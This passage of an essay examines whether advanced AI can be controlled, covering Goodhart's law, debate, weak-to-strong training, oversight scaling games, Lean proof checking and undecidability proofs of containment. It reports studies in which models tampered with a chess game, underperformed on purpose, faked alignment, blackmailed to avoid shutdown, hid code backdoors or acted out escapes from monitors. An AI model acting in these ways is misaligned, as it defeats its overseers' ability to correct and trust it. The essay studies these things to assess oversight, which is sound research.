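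One of his examples is *The Making of a Fly*, a biology book that two sellers' pricing programs listed at absurd prices on Amazon in 2011. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at about 1.2706 times the first's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by about 1.268, which is enough to raise it from $100 to $23 million in 52 rounds.

This supports Zittrain's point about combinations, but it is weak evidence for the value of explanation. Each program was simple enough to explain in a sentence, but nobody had considered the two together. A simple price cap would have prevented the trouble.

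### Access to a network's insides

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in their essay *AI is easy to control*, argue that the makers of a neural network have a kind of access to it that no parent has ever had to a child, or employer to an employee. They can read and alter every parameter, and training works out which way to adjust each one. They can also control everything the network perceives. In a comment on Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Belrose adds that people can cut a model's reasoning short, make it explain itself in ordinary language, or return it to an earlier state.

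Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that there is a huge gap between having a network's parameters and understanding it. Pope answered that this missed the point, because adjusting a system from the inside gives better control than rewarding it from the outside, even if the person doing it has no idea how the system works. If Pope is right, training is a counterexample to premise 4.

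He is right about behaviour that the training measures, but training can only correct differences that affect the error. Sam Marks, another commenter on the same post, imagined a system that knows its trainers press a thumbs-up button when they are pleased. If the button and the pleasure always go together during training, a network that aims to get the button pressed has the same error as one that aims to please people. The training formula then favours neither, and access to every parameter does not help unless somebody can tell from the parameters which aim the network has. Belrose and Pope expect human values to be easy for a network to learn and to base its decisions on. Marks was not convinced, since both aims seem about equally simple to a system that knows enough about the world.

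Soares's other objection concerns condition 2. Scientists' first theories often fail in new circumstances, as Newton's mechanics did at very high energies. Scientists can normally try again, but he thinks the first theory of how an AI system will behave once it can really overpower people has to be right.

### Optimising against a flawed measure

Marks's button is an example of a measure that can differ from what people want. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that this limits how far anyone can safely optimise a general-purpose AI system.

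Their argument starts from two gaps. The measure never captures everything the developer wants, and the trained system never satisfies even the measure exactly, because its training data, size and computing time are all finite. If G is how good a system really is, and ξ is the error in the measure, then its score is

M = G + ξ

A developer who picks systems with very high scores gets some that are very good and some with very large errors. The result depends on which kind is more common among the highest scorers.

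Suppose 999 in every 1,000 systems have accurate scores, and their real values are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The remaining system cheats, so it scores 100 although its real value is −20. A developer tests some randomly chosen systems and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Systems tested | Chance that the winner is a cheat | Average real value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
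| 10 | 1% | 8.8 |
| 100 | 10% | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −9.0 |

A modest search helps but a thorough one does harm, even though the average score keeps rising. A developer who sees only the scores cannot tell where the turning point is. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should limit optimisation in advance, for instance by stopping training early.

The mathematical results they rely on cover only certain families of distributions, and they infer that the harmful case is a "plausible default" because complicated human preferences leave many ways for the error to grow. They also assume that nobody corrects the measure along the way. In the example, a developer who finds a score of 100 suspiciously high can examine the winner and throw it out. Someone testing propellers can likewise check the best model by fitting it to an aircraft and flying it. Goodhart's law is most dangerous when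 there is no independent way to find out how good the winner is.

### The six conditions today

Condition 1, many trials, holds better for AI systems than for any earlier technology. Developers can run a model through thousands of situations and restore it exactly after each one, which no horse trainer could do. But some of the situations that matter most would be too dangerous to stage outside a simulation.

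Condition 2 holds for ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong answer or faulty code that someone catches. Soares and people like Narayanan and Kapoor mainly disagree about whether it will hold for much more capable systems. The latter expect strong defences elsewhere, such as better computer security, to contain the damage. The history of engineering cannot settle this disagreement, because it was written by people who survived the failures.

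Condition 3 holds in part. Programmers can test whether code runs and whether a chess program wins, but these measures may miss what people meant. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers told models to beat a strong chess program, and some tampered with the game once they judged that they could not win fairly. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast transport, where a crash is fairly easy to trace to a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still disagree about the harm. Much of the advice people want from AI is more like social media in this respect.

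The parameters of most current models stay fixed in use, which favours condition 4. Byrnes points out that a system that keeps learning would change after its makers had tested it. Belrose replies that the makers can include such learning in their experiments. A fixed model can also behave differently if it recognises a test, and Maier and colleagues cite experiments in which models deliberately underperformed or pretended to share their trainers' aims. Soares expects capable systems to find many ways of telling a real opportunity from a staged one. Condition 4 therefore holds for most everyday behaviour, but it is disputed for the behaviour that people worry about most.

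Developers can still stop systems that run on their own computers, as OpenAI did when it paused training of its latest models in September 2026, according to the Associated Press. Condition 5 fails once people have downloaded a model's parameters, because nobody can recall all the copies.

Condition 6 is the weakest. Training adapts a system to whatever its trainers measure. If they reject every version in which they detect a fault, versions with faults they cannot detect may still remain. Resistant bacteria spread in the same way, without any intention to deceive. In some experiments that Maier and colleagues cite, models tried to avoid being shut down, even by blackmail. The situations were artificial, so the experiments do not establish how often models would do this in ordinary use. Grace gives a reason for hope, which is that employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules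 to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If buyers of AI feel the same, developers will have a reason to make systems that do not look for ways round their limits.

A failure of condition 6 would also undermine the others. People learn little from trials that the system recognises, a measure is no use if the system can tamper with it, and a power switch may not work if the system has had time to prepare. Watt's engine and Morton's ether could do none of these things, so the long record of controlling them is poor evidence about whether people could control a system that can.

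## Overseeing a system stronger than the overseer

People who cannot judge a powerful learner themselves might build another machine to judge it. According to Premise 5, this does not help because of Towell's regress, in which people need another tool to check each tool unless the chain ends in something they can understand themselves. Otherwise they can only trust, which Towell writes "is what you do when alignment is not available".

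This regress assumes that an overseer must understand a system to judge its output, and that any overseer able to judge that output will be about as hard to understand as the system. Both assumptions are false for an overseer that mathematicians already use.

### Checking a proof nobody has followed

In the guessing game with 1.1 trillion rules, a slow learner may need thousands of years to find the right rule, but it can confirm the rule in a second if someone supplies it. Most computer scientists believe that many problems likewise have answers that are far easier to check than to find, though nobody has proved it.

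An expert may need months to check a long mathematical proof, but a computer can check it if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean. Every step must apply one of a short list of logical rules, and a small program called the kernel confirms that it does. The kernel is only several thousand lines long, so people can read it, and programmers have written independent versions to guard against bugs. People don't have to understand anything else in the process, including the AI system that produced the proof, because the kernel rejects any proof with a false step.

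OpenAI's mathematical work in 2026 shows how much difference this makes. In February the company tried an internal model on ten research problems, and it conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". By August it had solutions to ten more problems, and this time the model translated each argument into Lean, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The written version ran to 249 pages. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no "sorry", which marks an unproved step. The kernel would catch any false step the translator put into a proof, so people don't need another tool to watch the translator, although Towell's reasoning implies that they would.

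In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts generated by an unreleased model. They came from an evaluation in which the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that only about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version, and OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors. Some did, and a day later the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign and revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the ones without a Lean proof. Another mathematician, Melissa Lee, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his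 favourite problems. If a manuscript like that has no Lean proof to assure him that the theorem is true, he has to struggle through the argument or take OpenAI's word for it.

Checking can also be slow. OpenAI says its model took about 88 hours to find a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and then 17 hours to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Most of the 17 hours probably went on translating the proof into formal language, since running the kernel over a finished proof is usually quick.

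The kernel also cannot check whether a theorem is the one people intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Someone who forgets this can write a statement that doesn't mean what she intended, and the kernel will certify a correct proof of it. A person still has to read the statement, though that is much less work than reading the proof.

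### Where there is no checker

To use a checker like this on an AI system, the builder would need to state formally what it wants from the system. It can do this for some limits, such as "No payment leaves the account without a valid password." A programmer can prove that this limit holds for the short program that releases the money, without proving anything about the AI that requests the payment.

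Nobody has a formal statement of "gives good advice" or "does what we want". If someone proposes a formula for safety, somebody still has to judge whether it captures what people mean by the word. They can't compare it with a textbook definition, as a mathematician can with a Lean statement, because "safe" has no such definition. A system that optimises hard for a slightly wrong formula is subject to Goodhart's law, so its score can keep rising while it becomes less safe.

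People may recognise harm when they see it, even without a definition. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) prove that a group of weaker overseers can hold a stronger agent's rate of violations to a chosen target, even if none of them understands everything the agent can do. Their method makes the agent more cautious after each violation and less cautious after each safe action. It requires a harmless default for the agent to fall back on and somebody to notice the violations. Because it allows some violations, it is no use where the first one would be a disaster.

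### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, suggested a way for a weak judge to settle questions it could not settle alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and training rewards whichever one convinces the judge. They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing it.

Suppose a ledger lists 1,048,576 payments and one system reports their total, but the judge has time to look up only one payment. A second system, the challenger, disputes the total, so the first must give a total for each half of the ledger. The judge checks that these add up to the reported figure. If that figure is wrong, at least one of the half totals must be wrong too, and the challenger points to it. The first system then has to split that half in the same way. After 20 splits, the dispute is about a single payment, which the judge looks up. The judge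 can therefore catch an error in a sum of over a million payments with 20 additions and one lookup. If the first system's totals are all correct, the final payment will match the ledger whichever halves the challenger picks.

The judge understands neither system, but the chain ends in something the judge understands completely. Reaching that point depends on the question splitting neatly into parts and on the challenger knowing which part is wrong. A dishonest debater may instead offer an argument with hundreds of steps, in which the honest debater is sure there is a mistake but cannot find it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Overman and Bayati cite 2025 work by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues on the conditions under which debate still works against such arguments.

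Experiments with debate have given encouraging but limited results. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues set questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges picked the right one of two answers 88 per cent of the time after a debate, against 60 per cent without one. Debate raised the accuracy of weaker language models acting as judges from 48 to 76 per cent. But the debaters were ahead mainly because they had the story, and a judge given the same story could have followed their reasoning easily. In the same year Zachary Kenton and colleagues compared many tasks. Debate helped weak judges most when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, and the results were mixed when both had the same information. Towell worries about the second situation, in which the judge has all the facts and still can't follow the reasoning.

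### Judges who already know the answer

In these experiments, the judges had no particular reason to favour either side. In practice, an overseer usually knows the model's answer and knows that the model is usually right.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested overseers in that position. They recruited 192 people online and gave them hard questions with two possible answers, along with a version of GPT-4 that got 75 per cent of the questions right by itself. Everyone could question the model at length, but half first read its arguments for both answers, a simple procedure similar to debate. The arguments gave no overall advantage, though they made people more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. In a second study, people searched the web to check the model's answers and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

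Someone who copied the model's answers would have scored 75 per cent without catching any of its mistakes, and would score 99 per cent the same way with a model that is right 99 per cent of the time. An overseer's overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of her oversight. Her usefulness depends on how often she is right when the model is wrong, and she gets fewer such cases to practise on as models improve.

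Recchia and colleagues also revisited a more hopeful result from 2022, when Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. On the factual questions in that study, people who talked with the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. Some of the gain may have come from people simply answering when they knew the answer and copying the model when they didn't. This policy stops helping once the model knows everything its overseer knows. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that where the AI was better than the people, the combination typically did worse than the AI alone.

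A near-optimal builder might have none of these human biases, but it would still have a reason to defer. If a system is right 99 times in 100, then before the judge sees any other evidence, the system's answer is 99 times more likely to be right than wrong. A rational judge should overrule it only on evidence at least 99 times more likely to appear if the answer is wrong than if it is right. The more reliable the system has been, the stronger this evidence must be, and a judge that can't follow the system's reasoning will seldom have it.

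### Training a strong system with a weak teacher

Overseers will make mistakes, but a stronger system trained on their judgments does not always repeat them. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had a weak model label examples and trained a much stronger model on those labels. The stronger model usually did better than the weak one, apparently because it could already do the task and the labels only had to indicate which task people wanted.

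They measured success as the share of the gap that the student closed:

(student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score of the same strong model after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has closed half of the gap. On ordinary language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level model performed about as well as GPT-3.5, provided the training encouraged it to keep its own answers when they differed from the teacher's. Students closed only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the task that comes closest to judging what people want.

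All of those models are several generations old, but the reason for the effect probably still holds. Hunter Lang and colleagues (2024) showed in theory that a student can correct its teacher's errors when they are scattered among similar examples that the teacher labelled correctly. But if the teacher makes an error consistently, as when human overseers always prefer the flattering answer, the student's labels contain no evidence of the error.

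The formula also includes the ceiling, which a real overseer won't know. Burns and colleagues could calculate it because they had the correct answers and were only simulating an overseer who lacked them. A builder overseeing a system stronger than itself may well get better behaviour than its labels would suggest, but it can't measure how much better.

### Measuring oversight as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to find out how fast oversight gets worse as the overseen system pulls ahead. They treated it as a game between a Guard, usually the weaker player, and a Houdini that tries to get past it. They rated both by the Elo system, which comes from chess. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

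1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

The Guard has a 50 per cent chance of winning when the ratings are equal, 24 per cent when it is 200 points behind, and 9 per cent when it is 400 points behind.

Each model also had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. If one model is rated 400 points above another, people would prefer its answer about 91 per cent of the time. The researchers wanted to know how much a model's skill at guarding and at escaping rises with its general rating.

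"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" predicts that as a model's general intelligence increases, its skill at a task will stay flat at first, then rise, then level off. The paper tests this on a children's game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who goes first and says 1, then 6, 11 and 16, always wins, so a program that knows this and goes first will beat even a far more intelligent opponent. The language models' results roughly followed the predicted pattern.

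This levelling off matters for premise 5 because an overseer whose task has a ceiling doesn't have to keep up with the system it oversees. The Lean kernel is one such overseer. A cleverer author may write longer proofs, but each step is as easy to check as before.

The four games that stood in for real oversight were harder:

- *Mafia.* Five villagers, the Guards, try to work out through discussion which player is secretly the Mafia, who eliminates one of them each night. More capable models were better at both roles, but their detection improved faster than their deception.
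- *Debate.* Two Houdinis argue for opposite answers and the Guard is the judge. On the main set of questions, more capable models made better judges but were no better at winning as debaters.
- *Backdoor Code.* The Houdini hides a fault in a program so that it passes the usual tests but gives a wrong output on one input the Houdini has chosen. The Guard reads the code and has to spot it. Here the Houdinis improved faster. This was because more of their faults worked, and the faults that did work were no better hidden.
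- *Wargames.* One model plays an AI that is trying to escape from a fictional company and another plays its monitor, while a third narrates events and decides who won. More capable models were better monitors and hardly any better at escaping.

### Many small steps

A Guard that would lose to a much stronger system might beat a slightly stronger one. In nested oversight, people use a model they trust to align a slightly stronger one, then trust the newly aligned model to align the next. This responds directly to Towell's second assumption, since no overseer has to judge a system far beyond itself, but the method works only if every stage succeeds.

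Suppose the target is 1,000 general points above the first Guard, and skill at the game rises point for point with the general rating. Suppose also that a Guard is 600 points better at the game than a Houdini of the same general rating. In a single stage, the Houdini's lead of 1,000 outweighs the Guard's 600, and the Guard is 400 points behind. With five stages of 200 points each, the Guard is 400 points ahead every time. Engels and colleagues' formula then gives these chances:

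| Stages | Chance of success at each stage | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% |
| 5 | 91% | 62% |
| 10 | 95% | 58% |
| 20 | 96% | 44% |

Extra stages make success more likely at first because each gap is smaller, then less likely because there are more chances to fail. When the Guard has no advantage over an equally capable Houdini, extra stages only make success less likely. For example, with a total gap of 400 points, one stage succeeds 9 per cent of the time and two stages succeed 6 per cent of the time.

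Engels and colleagues applied the formula to their four games, with the best number of stages for each and a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances fall further for stronger systems. The much higher figure for Debate hardly counts as a success, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

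These numbers suggest that nested oversight can't be relied on to work, but they are rough. The researchers ran only single stages and calculated the chains from the fitted lines. A prompt had told the models to deceive, and acting out an escape is very different from escaping. Many of the hidden faults in Backdoor Code would have been obvious to a human programmer. The games also differ too much to give a general rate at which oversight fails. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for forms of oversight in which the Guard starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than the Houdini does.

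None of the chances is zero, which matters for Towell's argument. Relying on a chain that works one time in ten would be reckless, but if it works even once, the loss of control wasn't necessary.

### Ten stages at 90 per cent

If a chain has ten stages and each independently succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. For the whole chain to succeed 90 per cent of the time, each stage would have to succeed about 99 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues make a similar calculation for oversight that people have to repeat over the years. If each round carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control for good, the chance of still being in control drops below half by the seventh round.

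The stages would probably not be independent. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts together in October because one contained the faulty sign and the other two used its construction. Overseers from the same company, with similar training data and methods, are likely to share blind spots too.

Shared blind spots raise the calculated chance that every stage in a chain is sound. If all ten stages depend on the same method, and that method has a 90 per cent chance of being sound, the whole chain has a 90 per cent chance, compared with 35 per cent if the stages were independent. But shared blind spots make oversight weaker when several overseers watch the same system. Three overseers that each miss 10 per cent of faults independently will all miss the same fault only once in 1,000 times. If they have the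 same blind spot, this happens once in 10 times, and the second and third overseers add nothing.

The assumption that every stage is equally likely to succeed is at least as doubtful. If the first stage has a 90 per cent chance of success and each later one is 5 percentage points less likely to succeed than the one before, the chance that all ten succeed falls below 2 per cent. On the other hand, the calculation treats every failure as final. If the builder noticed half of the failures in time and could repeat those stages, a chain of ten stages at 90 per cent would succeed about 58 per cent of the time. The figure of 35 per cent therefore shows why a builder should be wary of a plan in which each step looks fairly safe, but it is not a forecast.

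### Handing the research to machines

The builder could also ask AI systems to invent better methods of oversight, which is part of what people mean by automating alignment research. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes this as a popular idea among safety-minded people in and around the leading AI companies. He welcomes some help from capable AI but thinks full automation "seems a contradiction in terms". If machines do all the later research, building the first of those machines is the last alignment work that people do, and they have to get it right without the research those machines were meant to produce. I. J. Good's hope of learning about control from a docile machine had the same difficulty.

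The contradiction disappears if people keep checking the results, so it matters which results they can check. They can test whether a new method finds a hidden aim that somebody deliberately planted in a model. They can't yet test whether the same method will work on a system much more capable than any that exists, which is what they most need to know. Automated researchers could therefore produce many sound findings and one persuasive, untested argument that the findings apply to much more capable systems. Conitzer doubts that people would resist such an argument, noting that experienced judges already tend to defer to fairly simple programs that label a defendant "high-risk".

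A large volume of work to review would make this worse. The guide to OpenAI's October manuscripts was itself about 40 pages long, and the mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo found even reading the abstracts overwhelming, according to Infobae. Mathematicians can at least use Lean to check much of the work in a batch like that, but alignment researchers have no comparable tool for most of their questions.

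Conitzer also raises the possibility that an AI system will come to think in concepts that people don't have, a problem that neither debate nor a chain of overseers would solve. Even if the system wanted people's opinion, asking for it could be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can say something useful about dinner or the park, but it doesn't understand the question about the move, and having a second, more honest person explain it wouldn't help. This would be a stronger version of premise 5 than Towell's, because the helper could be entirely trustworthy and still be useless. Conitzer doesn't claim that this will happen. He mentions that some people believe human intelligence is universal, perhaps a little slow but eventually able to understand anything. He isn't so sure, and suggests that quantum physics may already be at the limit of what people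 can grasp intuitively, even though they can predict the results of its experiments.

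## Mathematical proofs that control is impossible, and what they assume

A theorem would be the most direct way to justify the word "necessarily", because experiments can show that oversight often fails but not that it must. Several researchers believe they have such a theorem. Most of their proofs rely on Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

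### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which. For example, a few lines of code can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when they find one. Knowing whether this program ever stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

The halting problem is to write a checker that can determine whether any given program will stop on any given input. Turing proved that this is impossible. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker predicts that the program will stop, the program loops for ever, and if it predicts that the program will run for ever, the program stops. The checker is wrong either way. Legg's program for defeating a predictor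 uses the same trick.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. No checker can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. Properties of a program's text, such as its length, may be easy to check. In the preprint *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) uses this kind of argument to conclude that no program can infallibly certify general intelligence, even its own. Rice's theorem seems to threaten control because "never harms anyone" is also a property of behaviour.

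### The containment proof

The best-known attempt to carry out that threat appeared in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes in data D about the state of the world and acts on the result. Containing it means stopping it whenever it would harm humans and letting it act otherwise. Their argument goes like this:

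1. Containment needs a checker that always finishes and correctly reports whether R, given D, will harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something that harms humans.
3. HaltHarm gets to the harmful part only if T stops, so it harms humans exactly when T stops.
4. Anyone with the checker could therefore apply it to HaltHarm and find out whether T stops. This would solve the halting problem, so the checker cannot exist.
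5. A superintelligent machine can run any program, including HaltHarm, so no procedure can contain it in every case.

The first four steps are sound. Step 5 is too broad, because it also applies to an ordinary laptop, which can run any program that fits in its memory, and to a person with paper and a pencil, as Alfonseca and colleagues note, quoting Turing. They admit that people use smartphones every day without proof that opening an app will not start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but that doubt is not part of the theorem.

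The definition of containment also requires letting harmless machines act. If people cannot tell whether T stops, they can refuse to run HaltHarm. At worst, they block a harmless program, which hurts no one. The theorem rules out a checker that is always right, but it allows one whose only mistakes are blocking harmless programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods might bring the error rate close to zero, but never to zero. They also narrowed their claim between versions of *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. In the 2016 abstract they called containment impossible in principle, while in the 2021 abstract they said this only of "total containment".

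The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge replied within weeks with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers write particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Engineers could also design an AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Gödel and Turing that any AI expressive enough for general intelligence will behave unpredictably. But a language that can express unpredictable programs can also express predictable ones, such as CSER's example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. CSER adds that a system that is predictable in principle can still surprise its makers in practice.

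Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to illustrate how hard checking can be, though later progress has made the example more encouraging. Among very simple machines with a given number of internal states, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most marks on a blank tape before stopping. No general method can identify busy beavers. In 2021, nobody could yet prove that about 40 five-state machines would run for ever. By 2024, an online collaboration had settled every remaining case, and a computer had checked the proof that no five-state machine could beat the 1989 record holder.

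An undecidable problem can therefore be solved for all machines of a given size, but the methods must become more complicated without limit as the machines grow. This partly supports Towell, because no fixed checker works for systems of every size. A builder could still stop at a size it can check.

### Yampolskiy's wider case

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, draws on several fields rather than a single theorem to argue that people cannot fully control advanced AI, in the journal article *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). His earlier preprint, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), gives the example of a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. A car under explicit control stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway, which can be dangerous. At the other extreme, a car that decides for itself what is good for the passenger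 might stop at a gym without being told, and its passenger has hardly any control.

He also has a short proof that complete control by command is impossible. If someone orders a machine, "Disobey!", it disobeys whether or not it follows the order. So no machine can carry out every order that can be put into words. But control in Towell's argument does not require a machine to carry out every order. A passenger can still switch off a car after giving it a paradoxical order.

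Yampolskiy is right that nobody has formally proved that people can control a superintelligence. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that control is impossible.

### Gates for systems that improve themselves

Two 2026 preprints address whether an automatic gate can decide which changes a self-improving system may make to itself. Neither lists a journal or conference that has reviewed it. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject all other changes. They checked their main theorems by computer, using Lean.

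In the proof, a program scores 1 if it prints 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. The current program scores 0. The proposed replacement contains a copy of the gate and runs it on the replacement itself. If the gate accepts the replacement, the replacement prints 0, so the gate has accepted a change that improves nothing. If the gate rejects it, the replacement prints 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

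This is the prankster's program again, but here it resembles something that happens in practice, where a system that can predict its examiner's verdict can learn to satisfy the examiner instead of improving. The theorem still holds if the gate makes random choices and is allowed to be wrong a third of the time. Keeping the gate's code secret may stop anyone from finding the proposal that defeats it, but the proposal still exists. The theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a person.

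It also does not apply when the gate works within fixed limits. Suppose the gate tests at most 100 proposals, runs each for at most a million steps, and counts only what they do in that time. A proposal that uses the trick has to run the gate's entire procedure as part of its own run. That takes more than a million steps, so the proposal runs out of time and scores 0. Within such limits, testing every proposal finds an improvement whenever there is one.

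However, the improvement is only in the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues show that this score can rise while the program's ability falls, even without any trickery. Suppose a program solves ten tasks but too slowly for the test, so it scores 0. Each new version solves one more task quickly but gives up on another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

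Mistakes can also pass from one version of an AI system to the next. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a few poisoned test tasks led a system to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on websites. Its successors inherited the instruction and kept writing insecure code, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

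### Gates that may make mistakes

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, allows the gate to make mistakes and asks how they add up. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the nth proposal if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ the chance that it accepts it if it is safe. He sets two conditions:

δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … < ∞

TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … = ∞

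The first condition keeps the total risk finite. If δₙ is 0.1/n², for example, the sum is about 0.16, so the chance of ever accepting an unsafe change is at most about 16 per cent, even if every proposal is unsafe. The second condition ensures that the gate never reaches a point where it accepts almost no good changes.

Scrivens first considers a gate that looks at certain features of a proposal and classifies it as safe or unsafe. If safe and unsafe proposals can have the same features, then

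TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙᵝ

where β is less than 1 and C depends on how much the two kinds overlap. A gate that becomes stricter about unsafe changes must therefore turn away more safe ones as well. When the risk falls at least as fast as a power of n greater than 1, as it does in the example, the total of the TPRs is finite and the second condition fails.

For one degree of overlap and a total risk budget of 1, he calculates that such a gate would accept on average at most about 87 of a million safe changes. But he admits that both conditions can hold if the risk falls more slowly, for instance as 1/(n · ln² n). The impossibility therefore has an exception even for this type of gate, although it would still accept good changes very slowly.

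The constructive half of the paper uses a gate that accepts a change only if it can prove the change is safe. Suppose a drone's controller is known to keep it at least 2 metres from every obstacle on a set of test routes, and that changing the controller's parameters by one unit can shift the drone's path by at most 4 metres. Then any change of less than half a unit shifts the path by less than 2 metres, so the gate can accept it as safe on those routes without checking what the new parameters do. Such a gate never accepts an unsafe change. If it can prove the safety of half of the safe changes, it accepts 500,000 of every million.

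The comparison between 87 and 500,000 is less impressive than it looks, because the first gate has access to only some features of a proposal, while the second has access to every parameter and to how far a change can move the drone. The number of accepted changes also doesn't measure progress, since all 500,000 controllers lie within half a unit of the original. To go further, a builder has to prove another controller safe and start again from there.

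Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. He tested 50 changes inside the permitted range, and none made the model much worse at predicting text, which was his only criterion for safety. However, the method depends on a limit on how much a change could matter, which he estimated but did not prove.

### A model of failing oversight

A preprint dated November 2026 seems at first to support Towell more directly. Li and Lu (2026), in *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, treat capability and control as two quantities that each change abruptly at a threshold, which mathematicians call a bifurcation. In their model, oversight holds as long as

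(μV + growth of V) / (ρu) < 1

V is the variety of the system's behaviour in bits, a measure taken from Ashby. Oversight decays by a share μ each year as staff leave and standards go out of date. People put in an effort u, and each unit of effort adds ρ bits of oversight. If oversight falls behind, it decays by a further share γ.

Suppose V stays at 10 bits, μ is 0.1 and γ is 0.2. People then have to add more than 1 bit a year to keep oversight working, but may have to add more than 3 bits a year to restore it once it has collapsed. If the model is right, letting oversight lapse even briefly could be a serious mistake.

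The model includes a condition under which control holds, so it does not show that control is impossible. Li and Lu conclude only that greater capability does not bring greater control, and they nearly assume this by writing separate equations for the two. They also keep ρ constant. If AI systems make each hour of oversight more productive, as supporters of debate between AI systems hope, ρ will rise and oversight may keep up.

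The model also predicts that the cost of oversight grows with the logarithm of the number of tasks a system covers. But Li and Lu report in an appendix that audit costs in practice follow a power law, which eventually grows much faster. They state that none of their claims has yet been verified on a real system.

### Building only what one can check

The proofs by Turing, Rice, and Alfonseca and colleagues all concern a checker that has to handle every possible program. A builder does not need such a checker, because it can choose designs it knows how to check, limit how long they run, and reject anything it cannot verify.

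Melo, Máximo and colleagues develop this reply in a peer-reviewed paper, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but argue that builders can prove that a few parts and ways of combining them are safe, then construct an unlimited number of safe systems from those.

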